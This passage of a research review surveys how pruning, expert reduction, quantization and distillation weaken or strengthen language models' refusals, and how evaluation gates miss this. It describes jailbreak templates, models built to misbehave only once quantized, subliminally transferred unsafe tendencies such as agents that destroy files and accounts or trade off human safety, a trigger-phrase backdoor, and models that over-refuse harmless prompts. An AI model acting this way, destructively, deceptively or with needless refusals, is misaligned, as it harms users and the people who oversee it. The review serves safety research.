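Some of the replies that no longer counted as refusals may have been broken sentences. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near its start, and they didn't judge whether the other replies were harmful. After pruning, Llama produced readable structured output for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, so it may have been unable to give useful instructions for much else.

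### What retraining restored

Developers rarely release a model pruned this way without first retraining it briefly, a step that Dhoka and colleagues call healing. Dhoka and colleagues drew their retraining data from six pools, one of which paired harmful requests and harmless instructions with the unpruned model's replies. With a million tokens divided evenly among the pools, the safety score returned to 96–104% of its original value in all four models. The mathematics score recovered to only 15–38% of its original value, or 29–58% with about four and a half times as many tokens.

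Refusal is therefore relatively easy to restore if the retraining data includes it, but the retraining copies the old behavior, including its faults. Before pruning, Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. The evenly retrained version still refused 59% of harmless prompts.

The researchers also tested a planner that ran short trial retrainings and then divided the tokens to maximize the combined scores. For Qwen, it allocated no tokens to the safety pool. The resulting model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its safety score was still 99% of the original because the gain on harmless prompts offset the loss on unsafe ones. A gate based on the combined score would therefore have accepted a model that had lost nearly half its refusals of unsafe prompts. Some users might prefer that model, since the original refused half of all harmless prompts.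 But the combined score does not show this tradeoff, and Dhoka and colleagues recommend always checking both refusal rates.

### Running fewer experts per token

An operator can skip part of a model without deleting anything. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends every token to the few it scores highest. Running even fewer experts saves time and takes a one-line change in common serving software. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, a setting earlier work had recommended based on accuracy. Generation became 15% to 28% faster when the server handled eight requests together. With 128 requests, the gain was at most 5% on four of the six models they timed.

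They sent 472 harmful requests to each model, first plainly and then inside jailbreak templates, which are wordings meant to get a model past its refusals. A safety classifier labeled the replies. These are the results for the seven models in their main test under a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers:

| Model | Harmful answers with all selected experts | Change with about two thirds |
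|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 points |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | −4.2 points |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | −5.3 points |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so all of these models would have passed an accuracy check. The increase in the first three rows was statistically significant, but the direction of the change depends on the model and the wording of the request. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on plain requests.

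The classifier may also overstate the harm, because it counts many partial answers as harmful. Two people who didn't know which setting had produced each reply found that clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and by 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The smaller rise could be due to chance.

Part of the difference between models comes from how they combine their experts. Some rescale the weights of the selected experts so that they add up to the same total. Others don't, so dropping an expert lowers the total. All five models without rescaling gave significantly more harmful answers at some reduced number of experts. Among the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had collapsed.

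Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found when refusals fail. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies turned from safe to harmful, and 92 of them already differed from the original at the first token. Running fewer experts only while the model read the prompt and produced that token reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful replies. On OLMoE the figure was 62%. Whether a model refuses is settled early, so a small error then can turn a refusal into a full answer. This explains how refusal can fail in a model that remains fluent, even if refusal doesn't depend on few weights or on low-scoring ones. One possible remedy is to run all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, which removed most of the increase.

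### Pruning that makes models refuse more

Moderate pruning can also make models harder to jailbreak, as Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection*. They applied Wanda pruning to LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 and tested them on 225 harmful tasks. Performance on standard benchmarks did not suffer, and the safety benefit depended on how safe the model was before pruning. They suggest that pruned models attend more sharply to the request itself and react more strongly to the artificial wording of a jailbreak. LLaMA-2 Chat belongs to the family that Wei and colleagues studied, so the same family can lose nearly all its refusals when a well-chosen 3% of weights is removed, yet become harder to jailbreak when routine pruning removes many more.

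Researchers can also prune weights to reduce harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the Wanda score to compare how strongly each weight is involved in unsafe and in safe replies. They then removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in steps, starting with the parts most involved in unsafe replies. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general usefulness dropped from 8.07 to 7.13. Removing 3% uniformly in a single pass instead left 11.2% of replies unsafe and reduced usefulness to 2.70.

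Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed far fewer deletions. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers under jailbreaks dropped sharply, and the models kept most of their other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. The pruned models also tended to refuse too much, and the researchers conclude that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal. Removing a weight can therefore increase or decrease refusal, and a score computed on ordinary text gives no indication of which.

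A model can refuse more often without being safer. In Zhang and Lange's smart-home tests, aggressive pruning could make dense models systematically refuse household commands they should have carried out.

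## Quantization: when rounding a model's weights changes what it refuses

Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight but rounds it so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a model takes up about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original, and anyone can make one with a single command. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies. The people who make these copies usually check that they are still capable but assume that they still refuse what the original did.

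### How rounding can undo training

With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. A quantization tool divides the weights into groups and spaces the allowed values according to the largest weight in each group. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe, the distance between neighboring values is

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

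and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of the step. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

Suppose safety training moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, so most of the difference remains.

Many quantization tools round so that the copy's weights or outputs stay as close as possible to the original's. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can erase a small change made by training. If training moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and the allowed values are whole numbers, rounding down gives a squared error of 0.09 and rounding up gives 0.49. The tool picks the smaller error and rounds down, which removes the trained change as redundant.

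The argument assumes that training moved the weights by little compared with the step between allowed values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts a trained change as surviving only if it is at least half a step. The argument also assumes that the original weights already lay on or near the allowed values, which is necessary for rounding to erase small changes completely. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses a boundary, and its rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the starting weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.02 carries about one weight in five across a boundary. Each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding then concentrates the change in fewer weights instead of erasing it.

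Yu and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights can undo much of its fine-tuning. DeepSeek had released their base model, DeepSeek-V3, in an 8-bit format, so its weights already lay on an 8-bit grid. They trained the model to answer in a particular conversational style, then rounded it to 8 bits again. Training raised the style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2, and rounding lowered it to 1.081 without harming general ability. When they searched for the rounding scale with the lowest squared error, the more accurate rounding removed more of the training, and the style score fell as low as 0.260, almost back to its level before training.

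Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a small update survived rounding in a model with 120 billion weights, again starting from weights on a grid. Rounding to 16 bits kept 34% of the update's size. In a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit parts, 7% survived, and no stored value changed in the 4-bit parts. Rounding also shrank the update unevenly, because a weight moves only if its change is large relative to the gap between neighboring grid values. That gap depends on the weight's size, not on how much the weight matters to the trained behavior.

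Neither experiment measured refusals. Applying the argument to refusals also requires assuming that rounding errors in the rest of the model don't make refusals systematically more or less likely.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

The clearest support for the argument comes from unlearning, training meant to make a model forget something, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. Developers keep the weight changes small so that the model doesn't lose other abilities, and small changes are the kind that rounding should undo.

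Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also protected the model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. One method reduced a score for reproducing the novels' text from 99.8 to 13.0. The score rose to 75.6 after 4-bit rounding but was 12.4 after 8-bit rounding.

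A control supports this explanation. A model never trained on the novels scored 14.3, and 13.6 after 4-bit rounding, so rounding didn't create knowledge of the books or make the test easier. It left the unlearned model close to the 4-bit version of the original. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods that adjust their rounding to a sample of text, gave much the same result as plain rounding.

Later work found that rounding restored less of the unlearned knowledge, or restored it only under certain conditions. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that unlearning's changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit values. Yet after rounding, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose by only about 5 to 7 percentage points. Even with changes this small, a few weights round to a different value, which may be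 why more of the knowledge didn't return. The methods whose effects survived rounding had mostly removed little knowledge, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points.

The effect also depends on which weights the tool rounds. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained the forgetting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. When they simulated rounding the adapter's weights to 4 bits, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for one method. The knowledge didn't return when they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result to 4 bits.

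Some unlearning survives quantization. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method whose forgetting holds up at both 8 and 4 bits, with no consistent recovery of the forgotten material. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes its method's resistance to training that ends where small changes to the weights, such as rounding errors, have little effect on forgetting.

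### Copies that kept their quality and lost refusals

Losing refusals differs from forgetting facts, and a developer needs to know whether ordinary quality checks would reveal it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models from four families with up to about 7 billion weights. Some copies used GGUF, a family of formats common for running models on personal computers, at levels from about 8 bits down to 2. Others used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

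Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and jailbreaks. Kadadekar flagged a copy as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points, though its refusals fell by 11.4.

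The three worst copies were the GPTQ and AWQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 68 and 62 points, and the GPTQ version of Phi-2, which lost 55. All three scored 3 to 8 points higher on quality than the originals. An 8-point gain from discarding information is a reason to doubt the quality measure, but a score like that would also get a copy approved.

| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by a model judge |
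|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 1, plus the near case | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The number of bits doesn't explain this pattern. None of the 4-bit GGUF copies was a hidden danger, but seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were. Another two of the 11, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them.

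Quality also failed as a general guide to safety. Kadadekar compared each quality measure with each safety measure across the copies of each model. In all 36 combinations, the two measures rose and fell together for at least one model and moved in opposite directions for at least one other.

Kadadekar then used four probes to look for a warning sign inside 17 of the models and copies. Three examined the model's uncertainty about its first word, its confidence more generally, and the direction in its internal values that separates refusing from complying. None of these three could tell dangerous copies from harmless ones. The refusal direction hardly moved in any copy, including those that had stopped refusing. In the fourth probe, neurons that responded strongly to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, in both safe and dangerous copies. A simple index of how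 refusals were worded was better than any of the probes at identifying the dangerous copies.

Language models labeled the replies. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 replies, agreed with the first on 89.9% and reclassified none of the ten flagged copies. However, the first judge's figures are smaller than the ones Kadadekar used for flagging. The 3-bit GGUF copy was flagged for a loss of 13.6 points, but no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.2 points in the first judge's count. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are too large for such differences to matter.

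### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found no consistent direction in the effect of quantization. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The other two models showed no significant change.

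In a second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, while the other two models' compliance rates didn't change significantly. The Llama copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

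A language-model judge produced these percentages. Qwen's increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33, compared with 6.2 by the judge's. The replies stopped at 128 tokens, and the judge often missed ones that had only begun to comply. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

Kaya also made 8-bit copies, to see how much replies change when quantization has almost no effect on a model's predictions. In two of the three models, fewer than one reply in ten matched the original word for word. The judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. But the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

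Qwen's 8-bit copy changed the verdict on about 54 of 562 prompts (9.6%), roughly 29 from harmless to harmful and 25 the other way. A list of the 29 requests that the original handled safely and the 8-bit copy didn't would look alarming, but it would leave out the 25 that offset them. Many replies in this test are close calls, so even a tiny change in the weights can change the verdict in either direction. With the 4-bit copy, 101 verdicts changed, 68 toward harm and 33 away from it, and only that imbalance is evidence of an effect.

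### Errors of the same size with different patterns

Rounding to 4 bits changes every weight slightly. Perhaps any change of that size would make Qwen more compliant and Llama less so. In that case, the shift would reveal a weakness of the model, and the details of the quantization method wouldn't matter.

To test this, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones to get the rounding error, then built models with altered versions of it. One had the sign of each error reversed, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.02 went down by 0.02. Three had the errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three had random noise of the same overall size.

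| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same error, sign reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Shuffled or random error, average of six | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The three rows differ, which suggests that the size of the error alone doesn't set the direction of the change. Shuffled and random errors produced changes that averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated change. Size still affects how far a model shifts in the direction set by its particular error. At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, but its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, so a check based on those predictions would probably have missed the shift.

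The controls have limits. Neither reversed error produced a significant change on its own, though each had a clearly different effect from the real error. For Llama, the three shuffled versions lowered compliance by 7.3, 1.0 and 6.0 points, on average nearly half the real effect, while the random noise didn't lower it. Six draws per model give only a rough estimate of a typical disturbance's effect.

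Qwen's results fit the idea that rounding undoes safety training, but Llama's don't, because rounding made Llama refuse more. If rounding undid safety training, the rounding error would point back toward the model before that training, and reversing the error would strengthen refusals.

Other 4-bit methods produce different rounding errors. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, the 4-bit GGUF format, shifted neither model, consistent with the small changes Kadadekar found for it. But the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B fell 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change. The two used different prompts, and probably different software, so knowing the model and the method may not be enough to predict the outcome. Kaya's measurements inside the models were no more helpful than Kadadekar's, because the real rounding error moved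 both models along the refusal direction as expected, but other copies also moved that way without changing their behavior.

Kaya also notes that people can deliberately construct a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

### Rounding the model's working memory

While writing a reply, a model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations, this key-value cache can take up most of the memory, so operators round it too, often without changing the weights.

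Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how rounding the KV cache affects refusals in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the harmful requests it refused with an unrounded cache and counted how many it complied with after rounding. The models lost the most refusals at 2 and 3 bits, but two failed with milder rounding.

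| Model | Collapse begins at | Refusals that turned into compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek | 3 bits | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama-3.1 | 2 bits | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% at 2 bits |

This count includes only changes from refusal to compliance, not changes in the opposite direction that might offset them, so small values would mean little. But simulated 8-bit rounding changed only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals, so the losses in the table far exceed that kind of instability. However, a standard 8-bit setting in vLLM, a common program for serving models, turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance, because its number format keeps less detail than evenly spaced 8-bit values.

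Operators usually monitor perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. That would reveal Qwen's failure at 6 bits, where perplexity rose 1,803-fold. But Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, even though the model lost about one in seven of its refusals.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to a few positions in the cache, called channels, whose values vary far more than the rest. Suppose the widest channel spans 30 units and one that matters for refusals spans 1. If all channels share 16 evenly spaced values, the step is 30 ÷ 15 = 2, so the narrow channel's whole range fits inside a single step and rounding erases almost all of its information. Giving each channel its own scale preserves the detail. At the most sensitive layer, this prevented more than 70% of the lost refusals in models such as Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, but only 30% to 70% in others,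 including Llama and Qwen. In some models, the channels that matter for refusals are among the widest, so separate scales help them less.

At 2 bits, quantization does more than make models refuse less often. Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before.

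### When the measuring tool changes too

Quantization can also change how a model phrases a refusal, and an automatic detector may then miss refusals that are still there. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express the problem as

measured change = true change + change in the detector's error

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after rounding. If the detector catches 90% of the original model's refusals but only 80% of the rounded copy's, the measured refusal rate falls from 54% to 48% even though the true rate hasn't changed. If the detector's error rates are the same for both models, they can make a real change look smaller, but they can't create a change or reverse its direction.

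Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful instructions each. Their first keyword detector missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long preamble. A corrected detector still overstated how much 4-bit rounding lowered refusals, giving a drop of 4.7 points, compared with 3.6 after calibration against human labels. By the calibrated estimate, harmful answers rose by 2.6 points, and replies that neither refused nor helped accounted for the remaining point.

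People labeled only 90 replies to those instructions, and the calibration assumes that they would judge replies of the same type the same way whatever the model's precision. If that assumption were off by 2.6 points in the wrong direction, the rise in harmful answers would disappear.

They also found a source of instability that Kaya's test didn't cover. With one common 8-bit method, a reply can depend on which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. For SmolLM2-1.7B, changing the order of the prompts changed the refusal label on 35 of the 520 prompts at 8 bits and one at full precision. Of those 35, 15 were refused only in the original order and 20 only in the new one.

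A detector can also show a large loss of refusals where there is almost none. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose cache had been shortened by deleting entries, not by rounding them. Keyword matching showed refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, because it missed refusals phrased in words that weren't on its list. A trained classifier put refusals at 99.0% before and 99.5% after. The two methods disagreed on 56 replies, and a human reader agreed with the classifier on 53 of them.

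### Whether refusals erode

Rounding weights to 4 bits affects refusals differently from model to model. The term "erosion", which suggests that refusals wear away gradually as the number of bits falls, therefore describes some averages but not the behavior of individual models. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, compliance rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

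In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 313 forbidden requests and found that 4-bit rounding didn't raise the share of harmful answers in any of them. They also measured how often danger-related words came closer to the surface inside the models for a dangerous prompt than for a harmless one. This fell from 89.5% to 85.4% in the smallest model. Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing in any model.

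One of the six was a model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed by editing its weights. In that model, 4-bit rounding raised danger recognition from 59.3% to 67.9%, and harmful answers fell slightly, from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. If so, rounding can bring back a little of a removed safeguard in the same way it brings back forgotten knowledge, by blurring the most recent fine adjustments to the model.

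Rounding weights to 4 bits can therefore make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model and the particular copy. Quantizing the cache can cause a sudden drop in refusals. Gemma-2 lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2, so a test at one setting is a poor guide to the next.

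## Distillation: behaviors missing from the student's training examples

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually because developers want a smaller or cheaper model that does the same work. Unlike pruning and quantization, it leaves the original model unchanged. If the training examples never call for a refusal, the student may not learn to refuse harmful requests, even if the teacher does.

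### Two ways to copy a teacher

In the simpler method, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the written answers, token by token. Developers can do this with any model they can query. The other method needs the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 60% and "The" 40%, a written answer shows the student only one of them, while the probabilities show both.

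Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use this loss for each token:

loss = (1 − α) × (−log q(y)) + α × Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, y is the token in a reference answer, and α sets how much the teacher counts. The first term shrinks as the student gives the reference token a higher probability. The sum in the second term runs over all tokens and is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Paris" 60% and "The" 40%, while the student gives them 90% and 10%, the sum is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Some versions first divide both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely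 tokens count for more.

Both methods average the training loss over prompts the developers chose. If none of those prompts is harmful, a student that would refuse every harmful request can have the same loss as one that would refuse none.

### Refusals never learned and refusals lost

A student that starts from random weights, or from a model without safety training, never learns to refuse harmful requests if its training examples contain no refusals. But many students start from a small chat model that already refuses, and training can weaken those refusals. To detect this, developers have to compare the student with its starting model as well as its teacher. In Jahan and Sun (2025), *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, a student trained on harmless medical answers responded unsafely to 86% of test prompts, compared with 46% before training and 66%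 for its teacher.

A student can keep refusing harmful requests even when its training examples contain no refusals. As a control in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh copy of each of two chat models on that model's own answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The Llama-2 copy complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1 for the original, and the Qwen2.5 copy complied with 6, compared with 4. The refusals probably survived because a model trained on its own answers has little to change.

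### Harmless training that raised harmful compliance

Budathoki and colleagues distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights into chat models from the same families with 2 to 3 billion. The training data was Dolly, a set of about 11,400 everyday instructions with reference answers, and α was 0.5. One version of the data used each family's chat template, which marks where the user's and the model's turns begin, and the other presented the same examples as plain text. They tested all the students in the chat format, as most users would encounter them.

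| Student and test | Harmful compliance before | After plain-text distillation | After chat-format distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

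Chat-format distillation raised compliance by 1.5 to about 8 points on two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. It also raised the task score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 20–22 to about 29–30. An acceptance gate that used only this score would have approved all three students and ranked the chat-format versions above the safer plain-text ones.

Much of the damage occurred even without a teacher. When the researchers trained Gemma on the reference answers alone, in the chat format, its compliance on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2%. Qwen suffered about as much damage without a teacher as with one. LLaMA suffered more with a teacher, and its compliance on HarmBench was 39.8%, compared with 22.5% without one.

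The researchers also tested different formats for the teacher and student, but only with LLaMA and Gemma. Compliance then stayed within 2.3 points of its starting level. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but using the chat format for the student alone raised compliance by only 1.2 to 2.3 points. The large increases with chat templates appeared when both models used them. The comparison doesn't include task scores, so the mismatched students may have learned less.

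The researchers suggest distilling on plain text and deploying the student in the chat format. This gives only partial protection, because anyone who runs an open model can send it plain text. When the researchers sent SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, these students complied with 41% to 58% of them, compared with 20% to 45% before distillation. Some of the loss of refusals had moved to the plain-text format used in training, where a test in the chat format would miss it.

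The chat-format students had also changed internally. Their direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had a similarity to the original of only 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means no change. For the plain-text students, the similarity was at least 0.97. In Kadadekar's quantized copies, by contrast, the refusal direction hardly changed even when refusals disappeared.

### Losses that the main score misses

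In the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (April 2026), Wang makes the general argument that matching the teacher's main score doesn't establish that a student has kept the teacher's other abilities, such as refusing appropriately or knowing when not to answer. Developers often report that the two scores are close and treat the student as a substitute for the teacher. Wang lists nine kinds of loss and proposes that each distillation paper briefly state which abilities matter for the intended use, which ones the student lost, and why those losses are acceptable.

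The logical point holds without experiments, but the claim that such losses are common needs experimental evidence, and Wang's is uneven. Wang cites direct evidence from one study of distilled code models, which found behavioral differences of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. For losses in citing sources, Wang relies on general work about retrieval and citation, which doesn't measure what a student loses. For refusals, Wang cites three works, two of which are benchmarks that don't cover distillation.

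The third study does, but its training set included harmful prompts, so it isn't a case of omission. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach refusals directly by training three students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B showed no significant increase. A model classified about a third of the teacher's replies as careful discussions close to the boundary of what is safe, rather than plain refusals. Removing them reduced or reversed the decline in safety. Including harmful prompts in the training set is therefore not enough if the student learns unsafe behavior from the replies.

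Distillation can also make a model more cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students of a reasoning model leaked private information less often than ordinary chat models, but refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

A good score doesn't prove that the student learned from the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 image, audio and small text models. For some, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information. Those models often had the best accuracy. When students agreed with their teachers more than the controls did, the extra agreement was often greater on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers.

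### Tendencies the examples don't visibly contain

Harmless answers from an unsafe teacher can be unsafe to train on, because a student can copy behavior that its examples don't visibly contain. König and colleagues tested this by shifting their teachers' activations away from refusal while the teachers answered the same harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and its student with 60, compared with 4 for the unaltered teacher and 6 for the control student. The student therefore picked up (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's change.

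Llama-2 changed less until its teacher was highly compliant. The student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when the teacher complied with 94%. Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Earlier work found it mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

Tang and Yen found in *Imprinting* (October 2026) that a student model can acquire a teacher's behavior from examples that don't show it, even when the two models come from different families. They used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people in order to reach a goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions both had answered correctly. They trained students on these answers, then gave them new choices between a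 goal and human safety. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 31.0% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, which is from another model family, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and hardly any on Granite.

About 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, carried part of the signal. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these tokens from training narrowed the gap between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while excluding the same number of random tokens didn't narrow it. The gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers.

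The students didn't differ consistently in their refusals of harmful requests. But the two teachers didn't differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals are harder to transfer.

In April 2026, Dang, Xie and Younis reported a similar effect in agents (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*). They trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then gave it safe tasks such as writing reports. They discarded every example that mentioned deletion or similar actions and trained the student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

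Some of that increase came from the format of the examples, which taught students to act at once. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. In a test where agents could investigate before acting, the biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original. Results varied widely between training runs, and students trained with the same recipe chose destructive actions on 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the ambiguous tasks.

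### What decides whether a behavior carries over

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to act destructively mainly when a particular phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behavior. Refusals similarly depend on a harmful request, which harmless examples never contain. The tendencies that did carry over may have been affecting the teacher's answers all along. König and colleagues suppressed refusals while the teacher wrote the training examples, and Tang and Yen could identify the words their teachers' tendencies had changed.

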